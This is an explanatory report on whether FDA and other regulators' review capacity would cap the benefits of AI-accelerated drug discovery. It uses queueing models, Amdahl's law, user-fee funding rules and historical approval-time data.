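# Whether regulatory review capacity would cap the benefits of AI-accelerated biomedical research

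## How medicines and devices reach approval, and why review capacity is disputed

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency has examined the evidence and agreed that the product is safe and works. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European Union has the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and China, Japan and Britain have their own agencies. Each agency has a limited number of physicians, statisticians, toxicologists, chemists and inspectors to do this work. Its review capacity is the number of applications it can assess properly in a year with the staff, skills and tools it has.

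Companies now use AI to find the causes of disease and to design molecules, and many people in the field expect this to multiply the number of candidate medicines. If it does, applications could grow faster than review capacity, and patients could wait for treatments that companies have already developed. How serious this problem would be is disputed, and much of the dispute is about where in the approval process the time is spent.

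### The path of a new drug

Drug development starts in the laboratory, where researchers choose a target, often a protein involved in a disease, look for molecules that act on it, and test the promising ones on cells and animals. Before anyone gives the drug to a person, the company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for general readers, the IND must include the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials and anything already known from use in humans. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to respond. They can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if volunteers would face unreasonable risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, if the material given to volunteers is misleading, or if the application leaves out too much about the risks. Holds are rare, and more often the FDA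 comments on the design and the trial goes ahead.

Trials then run in three phases. The sizes, lengths and pass rates below are the FDA's round figures.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit, collect more safety data | About 33% |
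| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show benefit in a defined population, catch rarer and later harms | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, the three rates leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1. FDA staff are involved during the trials as well. The company has to tell them about new trial plans and serious side effects, and it can ask for advice, for example on the design of the large Phase 3 studies. So a drug uses some review capacity long before its maker asks to sell it, and drugs that fail use it too.

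A company whose trials succeed files a new drug application (NDA) or, for a product that comes from living material, such as a vaccine or an antibody, a biologics license application (BLA). According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must include everything from the animal studies to the Phase 3 data, along with the proposed label, patent information and any results from abroad. The review team first checks that the application is complete, and can refuse to file it if it is not. The team then has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision.

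The FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists who does what:

- The medical officer reads all the clinical studies and weighs benefit against harm.
- The statistician compares the way the company ran each trial with the original plan and carries out separate analyses of the safety and efficacy data.
- The toxicology specialist reviews the animal studies, including effects on reproduction and the fetus.
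- The clinical pharmacologist works out how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug.
- Chemists, biologists and microbiologists examine its composition and stability, the factory and the controls on manufacturing.
- The project manager draws up the review plan, keeps it on schedule and deals with the company.

The same teams review INDs. A supervisor in each discipline checks the work, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. These people cannot easily do one another's jobs. A spare statistician doesn't speed up an application that needs a chemist's review, so total headcount can overstate an agency's capacity.

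The project manager gathers the separate reviews and inspection reports into a single file, the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. Before that decision, the FDA can take any remaining hard questions to an advisory committee of outside experts, which meets in public. Each round of assessment, called a review cycle, ends either in approval, once the FDA and the company have agreed on the label's wording, or in a complete response letter explaining why the FDA will not approve the application in its present form. In the letter, the FDA may ask for new studies or only for better answers from existing data. The company can then revise and resubmit the application, which starts another cycle, or it can appeal or give up. Under an internal FDA manual (2016), a team that expects to issue a complete response letter can choose whether to read late material from the company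 immediately or leave it for the next cycle.

After a drug is approved and goes on sale, Phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients, because even a trial with 3,000 participants can miss an uncommon harm.

### Devices

Medical devices take a different set of routes, which depend on risk. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes class I as the least dangerous products and class III as those that sustain life, are implanted, or could cause serious injury if they failed. A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices and a few in class I need only a 510(k), a filing that shows the product to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can go through De Novo classification,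 and a humanitarian exemption exists for high-risk devices that treat rare conditions. Many simple products, such as elastic bandages, need no premarket filing. A PMA requires clinical trials, but only some 510(k)s do. Devices are therefore relevant to the question of review capacity, because a company filing a 510(k) may not need years of trials between finishing a design and submitting it to the regulator.

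### User fees, goal dates and two ways of counting time

American law once gave the FDA 180 days to review most new drug applications. By 1992 the agency was taking more than three times as long, and many medicines reached patients abroad first, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a history by the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO. Congress responded by passing PDUFA, which let the FDA charge drug companies a user fee on condition that the money went entirely to the review process and that the agency committed to time goals. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years. The FDA spends the fees on reviewers, support staff and information technology, and BIO says they now supply over 75% of the funding for human drug review.

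The FDA agrees to act on each application by a goal date. For a new drug, that date is ten months after the end of a 60-day filing period, or six months after it if the FDA grants priority review. A company can therefore expect an answer about twelve months after submission, or about eight with priority review. The FDA can meet the goal by either approving or refusing the application. Devices have a parallel scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains that companies in all four of the FDA's medical product programmes pay fees in exchange for performance goals, which they negotiate with the agency before each renewal.

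It is unclear whether this system could keep up with a sudden rise in applications. Companies pay one fee when they apply to market a drug and another each year for every approved product. They pay neither when they file an IND, so a wave of early candidates would add work well before it brought in application fees. The FDA does adjust its yearly revenue target for expected workload, and its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* includes commitments on capacity planning and hiring. But RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* (2026) reports that the agency sets its rates by the number of applications it expects from historical trends, which are a poor guide to a sudden change.

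The current drug agreement expires on September 30, 2027. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that the proposed successor, which would run through fiscal year 2032, keeps the same review goals for new drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the proposal would add a discretionary one-time extension of the goal date. For devices, RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* (2026) describes an agreement that aims for more consistent reviews rather than shorter ones. Under these agreements, the target speed of American review would be about the same in 2032 as it is today.

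Two measures of an agency's speed are easy to confuse. Review time is how long the agency takes to give its first full answer. Approval time runs from the first submission to final approval, including any time the company spends fixing its application. Suppose the FDA answers a standard application after twelve months with a complete response letter about a fault at the factory. The company takes eight months to fix the fault and resubmit, and the FDA approves the drug six months later. Review time was twelve months, and approval time was twenty-six months, including the eight when the FDA had nothing to review.

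Such cases seem to be common. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA issues too many complete response letters for drugs it later approves, and names manufacturing and facility problems as a leading cause even where the clinical data are strong. The Chamber is a business lobby, and the complaint suits its members. If it is right, manufacturing and facility problems cause part of the delay for patients, and more reviewers would shorten that part only by catching the problems earlier. To do this, the proposed agreement would add a meeting about facilities three to six months before submission and another after the inspection.

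### Where the bottleneck lies

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, forecast a regulatory bottleneck in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball expected drug development to speed up within a few years, with headlines, probably late in the decade, about a single company finding ten "computationally validated" drugs in a week. But "no American will feel those benefits", because the FDA would have a record approval backlog. A prominent start-up would threaten to move to a friendlier jurisdiction, such as the United Arab Emirates, and might go. The FDA and other regulators would eventually do something to clear the backlog, and many people would think it reckless. Ball called the scenario a "rough guess" and was confident enough to base policy on only some parts of it.

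A drug that has been validated only by computer has not yet been tested in humans, so it still needs an IND and all three phases of trials. If companies find such drugs in 2028 and trials take as long as they do now, most of the resulting marketing applications would arrive in the mid-2030s. A record approval backlog would form before then only if trials became much faster or regulators lost reviewers for some other reason. A backlog of INDs could form sooner, but Ball does not distinguish between the two.

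The economist Alex Tabarrok quoted Ball's forecast in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) and agreed that AI-discovered drugs will strain the present system. He attributed only part of that strain to a shortage of reviewers. Cheaper drug candidates could also make other regulators, especially China's, serious competitors. And as medicine becomes more personal, it is less suited to large randomised trials, which measure the average effect across many patients. Tabarrok also noted that American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, so if AI finds a new use for an old drug, they can act as soon as they trust the evidence, without waiting for the FDA. When a British trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped some patients with severe COVID-19, doctors were prescribing it within hours. Off-label use still requires evidence, however, which in this case came from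 a large trial.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the regulatory system. He expects AI to increase the rate at which drug candidates enter the pipeline and to produce drugs with larger effects and fewer harms, some of them entirely new kinds of therapy. Agencies designed their procedures on the assumption that most candidates fail and many are dangerous, and a typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA or the EMA. Amodei mostly proposes replacing or shrinking tests, for example by using computers to predict toxicity or recruiting fewer patients for control groups, and does not propose hiring more reviewers.

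Two months earlier, *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had instead concluded that "the bottleneck lies in the clinical pipeline". It cites a fall in FDA review time since 1992, from 26.6 months to 9.9, while the average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

The two companies disagree less than it appears. Amodei's seven to eight years cannot be time spent waiting for a decision on an application, since the FDA's goals for that are six and ten months. They are very close to OpenAI's 89.8 months, which is seven and a half years of trials. Amodei counts those years as regulation because agencies decide what a company must prove, while OpenAI counts them as clinical research because that is what happens in them. Both descriptions are fair, but only the months at the end, plus the 30 days for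 the IND and the advice in between, depend directly on the number of reviewers. On OpenAI's figures the final review makes up about a tenth of the time from the first human trial to a decision. (Both companies also sell AI to biologists, and have an interest in the belief that discovery is about to accelerate.)

OpenAI's comparison does not refute Ball, though, because it describes an agency handling today's flow of applications. A short average review in a quiet period gives little information about how the same agency would cope with twice or five times as many.

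In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei guessed that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He treated regulation as one of several constraints, alongside the speed of experiments, the scarcity of good data and the complexity of living things. He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a huge study. Drugs that work very well go faster. COVID-19 vaccines were approved in nine months, which Amodei still thought too slow. A delay of about a year per drug would be compatible with radical progress if a great many drugs went through in parallel.

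The argument depends largely on that proviso. A one-year delay for each drug does little harm if a thousand drugs can go through it at the same time, but that requires enough agency staff to review a thousand applications. In 2024 Amodei was mainly discussing how long one drug takes, while the 2026 warning concerns how many the system can handle at once, so someone could be relaxed about the first and alarmed about the second. The claim about better drugs also needs care. Replying to a later remark by Amodei that trials might take only a year, Ruxandra Teslo, in Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, distinguished a trial's chance of success from how quickly it can be run. AI may improve the first without improving the second. A higher success rate also adds to the regulator's workload, because if twice as many drugs succeed in trials, twice as many applications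 arrive, even if the number of candidates stays the same.

The dispute can be divided into three questions that evidence can answer. The first is whether review takes up much of the total time between a discovery and its use in patients. If it doesn't, even instant review would save little time at today's application volumes. The second is whether more applications would form a queue, which depends on how many arrive, when they arrive, and how close the agency already is to its limit. The third is whether review capacity can grow fast enough without leading to worse decisions. Agencies can hire more people or give existing staff better tools, but either approach could be too slow or let through drugs that a more careful review would have stopped. Epstein and Niazi (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, hope that AI will improve the FDA's gatekeeping and help it to tell "a necessary trial from a ritual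 one", but a regulator that misjudged this under a heavy load of applications could approve a harmful drug.

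## What a queue at the regulator could and could not limit

A regulator can delay a medicine by taking months to review it. It can also limit how many medicines come out, because its staff can complete only so many reviews a year. An agency can do well on delay and badly on throughput, or the reverse. An agency with enough staff to work on 5,000 applications at once could spend five years on each and still decide a thousand a year, while a tiny agency might finish every review in a month but decide only a dozen a year.

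### Delay

Suppose a drug takes 4.5 years to discover, 7.5 years to test in people and 10 months to review. The trial and review figures are close to the averages OpenAI cites, and the discovery figure is a rough guess. Review takes up 6.5% of the 12.8-year total. The table shows what happens if AI shortens discovery and trials but not review.

| | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Review's share | Speed compared with the first row |
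|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.5 years | 7.5 years | 10 months | 12.8 years | 6.5% | 1 |
| Faster discovery | 0.5 years | 7.5 years | 10 months | 8.8 years | 9.4% | 1.45 times |
| Faster discovery and trials | 0.5 years | 1 year | 10 months | 2.3 years | 36% | 5.5 times |

A ninefold improvement in discovery makes the path only 1.45 times faster, because the company still has to run the trials. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a step takes up a fraction p of the total time, and someone makes that step s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

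1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here discovery is 35% of the path and s is 9, which gives 1.45. Even instant discovery would give only 1.54.

By the same rule, an agency that approved each drug on the day its application arrived would make the path about 7% faster while trials take seven and a half years, but 56% faster once discovery and trials together take a year and a half. So people who expect AI to transform clinical trials have much more reason to worry about how long review takes than people who expect it to transform only discovery.

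Amdahl's law treats the length of each step as fixed, however many drugs are going through it. But review takes longer when applications arrive faster than staff can handle them.

### Throughput

An agency that could review 60 applications a year but received 120 would add 60 to its backlog each year. After five years, 300 applications would be waiting, and a company that filed then would wait five years for its review to begin. If its drug had taken six months to discover and a year to test, the wait and the review together would make up about 80% of the time from the start of discovery to the agency's decision.

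For patients as a group, though, the number of completed reviews matters more. The agency completes 60 a year whether companies send it 60 applications or 120, so the second 60 produce no additional medicines. How much patients lose depends on which applications the agency takes first. If it takes them in order of arrival, important drugs wait behind trivial ones. If it can pick out the important ones, as the FDA tries to do with priority review, patients lose mostly the less valuable half. The total benefit could also grow without more approvals if AI leads to drugs with larger effects and fewer harms, as Amodei expects.

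Shorter trials could overload the agency even if the number of drug candidates stayed the same. Suppose companies start enough trials each year to produce 60 applications, and a new method cuts the length of new trials from 7.5 years to one. Trials already under way would keep finishing at the old rate for another 7.5 years, while new ones would start finishing after one year. For the 6.5 years when both were finishing, the agency would receive 120 applications a year. If it could still review only 60, the backlog would reach 390, a wait of 6.5 years, which is as much time as the shorter trials had saved. In practice, companies would abandon or redesign some of the old trials, which would change the size and timing of the surge in applications. But the example shows how the delay calculation can mislead. Its path of 2.3 years is right if only one drug gets the new method, but far too short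 if every drug does.

Waits also grow before an agency reaches its limit. Applications don't arrive evenly, and some are much harder than others, so a queue can form in a busy month at an agency that could cope with the yearly average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with W in years and both rates per year. For an agency that can review 60 applications a year, 30 arrivals give a W of 12 days. At 55 arrivals it is 2.4 months, at 58 it is six months, and at 59 it is a year. Going from 55 to 58 adds about 5% to the workload and multiplies the time by two and a half. At 60 and above the formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles.

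The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Applications arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Reviews vary randomly in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones.
- One team handles the applications, one at a time, and no company withdraws.
- The queue has had time to settle at its average.

A single team that completed 60 reviews a year would need to finish one about every six days, and no drug regulator works like that. Fifty teams that each took ten months per review would also complete 60 a year. With fifty teams, the model gives an average wait for a free team of about one month at 55 arrivals a year and four and a half months at 58, on top of the ten months of review. These waits are shorter than with one team, but they rise just as steeply. The last assumption is also a problem, because a one-team queue close to full load can take decades to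 settle, and no agency's workload stays constant for that long. The formula is therefore poor for forecasting and useful mainly for explaining why a small rise in work can make a punctual agency late when it has almost no slack in its scarcest speciality.

### If the agency can hire

Suppose the agency that received 120 applications a year did hire, but its capacity took two years to match its applications because it had to raise money, recruit reviewers and train them. Applications jump from 60 a year to 120. By the end of the second year 120 are waiting, and capacity then doubles. The wait rises to one year and stays there, whereas without hiring it passed five years and kept growing.

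The wait stays at one year because the larger staff can handle each year's new applications but can't also reduce the backlog. To clear the backlog in two years, the agency would need a capacity of 180, and afterwards it would have 50% more staff than it needed. Managers might reasonably accept the backlog to avoid that overstaffing.

A bigger jump makes surprisingly little difference. If applications rose tenfold, from 60 to 600, and hiring raised capacity to match two years later, the wait would be 1.8 years. With that lag, the wait could never exceed two years, however large the surge, because within two years of any filing the agency would have the capacity to handle everything filed up to that date. A backlog would grow without limit only if capacity permanently fell short of applications.

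In the United States, funding for reviewers is only loosely tied to the number of applications, even though each company pays a user fee when it applies. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the law sets a yearly revenue target, which was $1.556 billion for that year. Annual fees on products already approved supply 80% of it, and application fees supply the other 20%, about $311 million. The FDA set the application fee at about $4.7 million by dividing that $311 million by 66.5, the average yearly number of fee-paying applications over the previous ten years, with some smaller filings counted as fractions.

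If applications unexpectedly doubled, the FDA would collect another $311 million, which would raise its total fee revenue by only a fifth. It could not save the money for later hiring, because the law requires it to reduce fees when its reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs. The FDA expected to begin the year with a reserve of about ten weeks, and the extra revenue would cover nearly 11 more. As the ten-year average rose over the following years, the FDA would charge less per application, and revenue would fall back to the target.

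Within a five-year fee agreement, a lasting increase must come mainly through a yearly step called the capacity planning adjustment. The FDA forecasts how much work will arrive, uses staff time records to estimate how many people that work needs, asks its managers whether they could use more money that year, and converts the answer into dollars. It made the forecasts for fiscal year 2026 in the autumn of 2024, a year before the fees took effect, and predicted that original applications to its drugs centre would rise from 115 in 2024 to 127. The adjustment was still zero, because the FDA thought the revenue it already expected would pay for any staff it gained.

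The managers' step seems to matter a lot. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported in October 2022 that the agency had overruled its own formula all but once, and that people still considered the formula's staffing level largely unattainable. More recently, American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* described turnover as a central risk to the next fee agreement, because the agreement's promises depend on experienced reviewers, statisticians and inspectors. An agency can have the money for a post but be unable to fill it, or fill it with someone who needs a long time to become useful.

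A two-year lag therefore looks optimistic for the FDA, at least under the present fee rules. With a four-year lag, a doubling of applications would lead to a two-year wait, which is still far from a permanent jam. It would be more worrying if the adjustment stayed at or near zero while applications climbed, because the FDA would then resemble the agency that never hired. Congress could prevent this by appropriating more money or changing the formula, though it normally revisits the fee law only every five years. Tools that let each reviewer handle more work could also help, if they proved safe.

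### Refusals and thinner reviews

In these examples, surplus applications sit unopened. The FDA has little room to let that happen because it has agreed to act on marketing applications by their goal dates, and it has only 30 days to stop a trial after a company files an IND. The proposed fee agreement would allow the one-time extension that Arnold & Porter describe, but one extension would not resolve a shortage that lasts for years. An overloaded agency with deadlines is more likely to spend less time on each application, or refuse more of them, than to leave them unopened.

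If the agency in the example had to decide all 120 applications within ten months, its reviewers could give each one half the usual attention. Its review time would stay at ten months and no backlog would appear in its statistics, so someone who judged the agency by those figures would conclude that it was coping. The harm would come later and be harder to trace, as reviewers missed side effects or turned down drugs that worked.

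Refusing applications keeps the agency on schedule too, but companies can resubmit, and each resubmission uses more capacity. Suppose staff can complete 60 review cycles a year. If one cycle in four ends in a complete response letter and every company that receives one resubmits, the agency can handle 45 new applications a year. If reviewers short of time start to refuse one in three, it can handle only 40. This exaggerates the effect, because a second cycle often covers less ground than the first and some companies give up. Still, an agency that refuses applications to save time may be further behind the following year. Review time would again look normal, and the delay would appear only in approval time.

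### How many candidates become applications

Ten times as many drug candidates would not necessarily lead to ten times as many applications, because companies choose which candidates to test. Suppose companies can afford to put 1,000 drugs a year into trials and, using the FDA's round figures, six or seven in every hundred get through all three phases. They file about 65 applications a year. AI then gives them ten times as many candidates to choose from, but no more money or patients for trials, so they still test 1,000. If better selection doubles the success rate, they file about 130 applications, compared with the 650 they would file if applications rose tenfold.

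The number of applications depends more on the cost of trials than on the number of molecules designed on a computer. If drugs with larger effects allowed smaller trials, as Amodei expects, and the cost of a trial halved, the same companies could test 2,000 drugs. At the doubled success rate, they would file 260 applications. Cheaper and faster trials would therefore bring more applications to review, and would also make review a larger share of the total time, as the delay table shows.

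Reviewers also spend time on drugs that never reach a marketing application. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA's drugs centre had 10,015 active commercial INDs and received 115 original marketing applications. The first figure counts every commercial IND for which the centre had received a document in the previous 18 months, and the second counts a single year's filings, so their ratio isn't a failure rate. The centre also handled 4,028 meetings with companies, some of them by written reply. If companies ran many more trials, this work would grow first.

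### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a more general account of uneven progress. It starts from William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services take up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper applies this idea to research as well as to ordinary production. If people still have to do some research tasks, a single round of automation raises the output of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Faster growth requires automation to keep spreading to the remaining tasks.

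Tasks of this kind are called weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because one seal failed.

How much a scarce input limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below one, the scarce input caps output, however plentiful the other is. In a hypothetical medical system with two equally important inputs, discovery and review, making discovery ten times more productive raises output by 34% if the elasticity is 0.3, and even infinite discovery would raise it by only 35%. The same tenfold improvement roughly triples output if the elasticity is 1 and more than quadruples it if the elasticity is 2.

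The earlier calculations are special cases of this formula. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and the overloaded agency, where extra applications add no approvals, corresponds to an elasticity of zero. Much of the disagreement about review capacity could therefore be described as a disagreement about the value of this elasticity, though nobody in the dispute describes it that way.

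Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value of 0.3 for the whole American economy. They take it from studies of how easily machines replace labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat those values as an upper limit for their own. They also note that although computing power has grown enormously since 2000, computers' share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if computing were abundant and other things scarce.

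They estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no further tasks had moved from people to machines, even with the same improvements in machines. For medicine, this would mean that better discovery tools bring diminishing returns unless trials and review also change.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. A related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

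Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Aghion and colleagues show that the model itself allows explosive growth if machines take over every task, and that with an elasticity of one it can happen even when people still do some tasks.

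Drug review fits the model imperfectly. Estimates based on machines and labour across a whole economy cannot establish how far better drugs would make up for fewer reviews. Patients also have partial substitutes for a new approval, such as the off-label prescribing Alex Tabarrok described, and these would raise the elasticity. But Jones and Tonetti assume competitive markets, where pay for a scarce task rises and attracts people and money. FDA review has no price that rises this way. When the FDA expects more applications, it divides the same revenue target among more payers and charges each less. RAPS reports that for fiscal year 2027, base revenue rose by almost 6% while the fee for a full application fell by 1.7%. A shortage of reviewers would not raise the fee, so extra money would require a decision by the FDA or Congress.

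## How long drug and device reviews have taken

The FDA approves a typical new drug in less than half the time it took around 1980. Most of the drop came in the 1990s, and approval times have been nearly flat for the past ten years. These times are a poor guide to the agency's spare capacity, because deadlines now largely determine how long a review takes.

### New drugs since 1979

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) uses FDA data on 662 approved drugs. It measures approval time, which includes any months a company spent fixing its application.

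| Period | Mean approval time | Median approval time |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 33.6 months | 27.1 months |
| 1987–1992 | 28.2 months | 23.8 months |
| First fee act, 1992–1997 | 18.6 months | 15.2 months |
| Second fee act, 1997–2002 | 16.1 months | 12.3 months |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of drugs took far longer than the rest. Under the second fee act, half of the drugs got through review within about a year, but the slowest tenth took roughly three years or more.

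Before 1992, long reviews contributed to what critics called the drug lag. In the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared when new medicines reached the United States and Britain, and found that British patients got many of them first. Beta-blockers became the standard example. British doctors were prescribing propranolol in the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976.

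The lag was a gap between launch dates, so review time accounted for only part of it. From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, which meant more trials before they could apply. By the early 1990s, though, the wait after applying was long enough to matter by itself, and patient groups, especially AIDS groups, were pressing the FDA to move faster.

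The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives median approval times for fiscal years 2016 to 2025. The yearly median for priority applications ranged from 6.9 to 8.0 months. For standard applications, it ranged from 10.2 to 12.0 months in every year except 2023, when it reached 15.0. The FDA attributes that increase partly to a larger share of drugs with longer deadlines, many of which also received a three-month extension. The increase may belong to a different year, because the report's text sorts applications by the year they arrived, but the label on its chart refers to the year of approval. The figures for the last three years are estimates.

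Over the same decade, companies filed between 129 and 175 applications a year, with no clear upward trend. Approval times and workload both held steady, so this period doesn't show how a surge in applications would affect approval times.

### Answers and approvals

Under the first fee act, the FDA promised to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six, and it generally did. Yet Berndt and colleagues found that only 14% of standard drugs were approved within 12 months, and only 22% of priority drugs within six. Under the second act, the shares were 20% for standard drugs and 23.5% for priority drugs.

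The FDA could meet a goal by sending a letter that approved the drug, called it "approvable" and listed what the company had to fix, or turned it down. The complete response letter has since replaced the last two kinds. All the drugs in this dataset were eventually approved, so the share of all applications that the FDA had approved by the deadline must have been lower still.

First-cycle approval rates are much higher today. For applications received in fiscal years 2015 to 2024, FDA figures show yearly rates of 69% to 89% for priority applications and 50% to 68% for standard ones. In the latest year the rates were 76% and 68%, and the standard rate could still rise. The denominator isn't entirely clear, because the FDA's report refers to applications filed in one place and applications approved in another. American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development* separately counts just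 over 600 FDA approvals of novel drugs and biologics since the start of 2015 and 157 complete response letters for such products, or about one letter for every four approvals.

These rates help to explain why the recent medians are eight and twelve months, which are the FDA's deadlines, counted from submission, for drugs with a new active ingredient. If more than half of the approved drugs pass at the first attempt, the median drug is one of them, and its approval time is close to its deadline. Drugs that need more than one attempt could take two years or five without changing the median. To tell whether those drugs are taking longer, one would need the mean or the time taken by the slowest tenth.

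### The two months added in 2012

Until 2012, the review clock started when the application arrived. When Congress renewed the fee law that year, the FDA and the industry agreed to add two months for drugs with a new active ingredient and for original biologics. They did this by starting the clock after the filing period, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2023*.

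The extra time was meant to let companies fix problems during the first cycle. Companies got a meeting before submission to agree on what the application should contain, a letter around day 74 listing early concerns, and further discussions in the middle and towards the end of the review. A study commissioned by the FDA from the consultancy Eastern Research Group found that the share of applications approved in the first cycle rose from 54.8% for those filed between 2008 and 2012 to 71.9% under the new arrangement. *FDA Approving Most New Drugs and Biologics During Their First Review* (Gaffney, 2015), which summarises the study, reports that reviews took longer, as planned, but that the FDA had missed only one goal date. The additional meetings burdened reviewers, particularly for priority applications, though the study found no case in which this affected the quality or timing of a decision.

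By a rough calculation, the average patient seems to have gained little time. Every application could now take two months longer, while about 17 in every hundred avoided a second cycle. The average drug therefore arrives sooner only if a second cycle adds more than about twelve months. In the earlier example of a factory fault it added fourteen, and with that delay the average drug would arrive less than two weeks sooner.

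The gain in capacity could be larger, because staff don't have to review the same application twice. If the agency that can complete 60 review cycles a year approved drugs at the first-cycle rate in every cycle, and every company it refused resubmitted, it would clear about 33 new drugs a year at a rate of 54.8% and 43 at a rate of 71.9%. The extra meetings would use up some of that gain. The new arrangement may also not account for all of the rise in approvals, since companies may have been submitting better drugs.

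Inspections of factories and trial sites remained a weakness and were "a 'black box' to many FDA reviewers and applicants", according to the study. Inspectors often visited late in the review cycle, when a problem was likely to lead to a complete response letter, and a shortage of staff with the right technical skills complicated some visits.

### Differences between FDA divisions

For applications submitted in fiscal years 2014 to 2018, the FDA division that handles anti-infective drugs typically gave its first answer about two months sooner than the division for digestive diseases and inborn errors of metabolism. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined whether some divisions were simply faster. It measured the time to the end of the first review cycle for 637 applications.

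Most of the variation came from the deadlines. A standard application with no new active ingredient has a goal of ten months, and three features change it:

- Priority review takes off four months.
- A new active ingredient adds two months.
- A major amendment, such as a new clinical study that the company sends in during the review, can add three months.

The mix of applications differs widely between review divisions. Priority applications made up 56% of the work in the anti-infective division and 6% in dermatology and dentistry. In neurology, 52% of applications involved a new active ingredient, compared with 4% in anaesthesia and addiction. Major amendments affected 36% of applications in the digestive division and none in transplant and ophthalmology.

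The deadline alone accounted for 82% of the variance in review time. Adding the division and the number of special programmes for serious diseases the drug qualified for raised this only to 85%. After adjusting for those differences, most divisions' review times were within two weeks of one another, and the cancer and blood-disease divisions were about two or three weeks faster than the rest. The FDA finished 97% of the reviews on time.

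This result could mean that the FDA distributes its staff well enough that no division falls behind, or that every division uses nearly all the time it is allowed, whether or not it is busy.

Strain might appear first in less visible work, such as holding meetings and answering companies' questions. For fiscal year 2022, when pandemic work was still taking up staff time, the FDA met all 12 of its review goals but only seven of 20 goals for these other tasks. For fiscal year 2024, it met all ten review goals and 25 of 32 goals for the other tasks, although the newer fee agreement had set lower pass marks for some goals. The number of these other tasks grew from 11,012 to 12,770 over the same period.

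The yearly reports leave out IND reviews because the fee agreement sets no goal for them. An early increase in AI-originated candidates would therefore be hard to see in the FDA's main performance statistics.

### Devices

For devices, the FDA counts the days an application spends with the agency separately from the days it spends with the company. When reviewers request more information by letter, the agency's count stops, and it starts again when the company replies. The averages below come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover decisions up to March 2026.

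| Route and fiscal year of receipt | Days with the FDA | Days with the company | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA, 2023 | 169 | 126 | 294 |
| PMA, 2024 | 170 | 146 | 316 |
| 510(k), 2023 | 75 | 66 | 141 |
| 510(k), 2024 | 75 | 69 | 143 |
| De Novo, 2023 | 132 | 131 | 263 |
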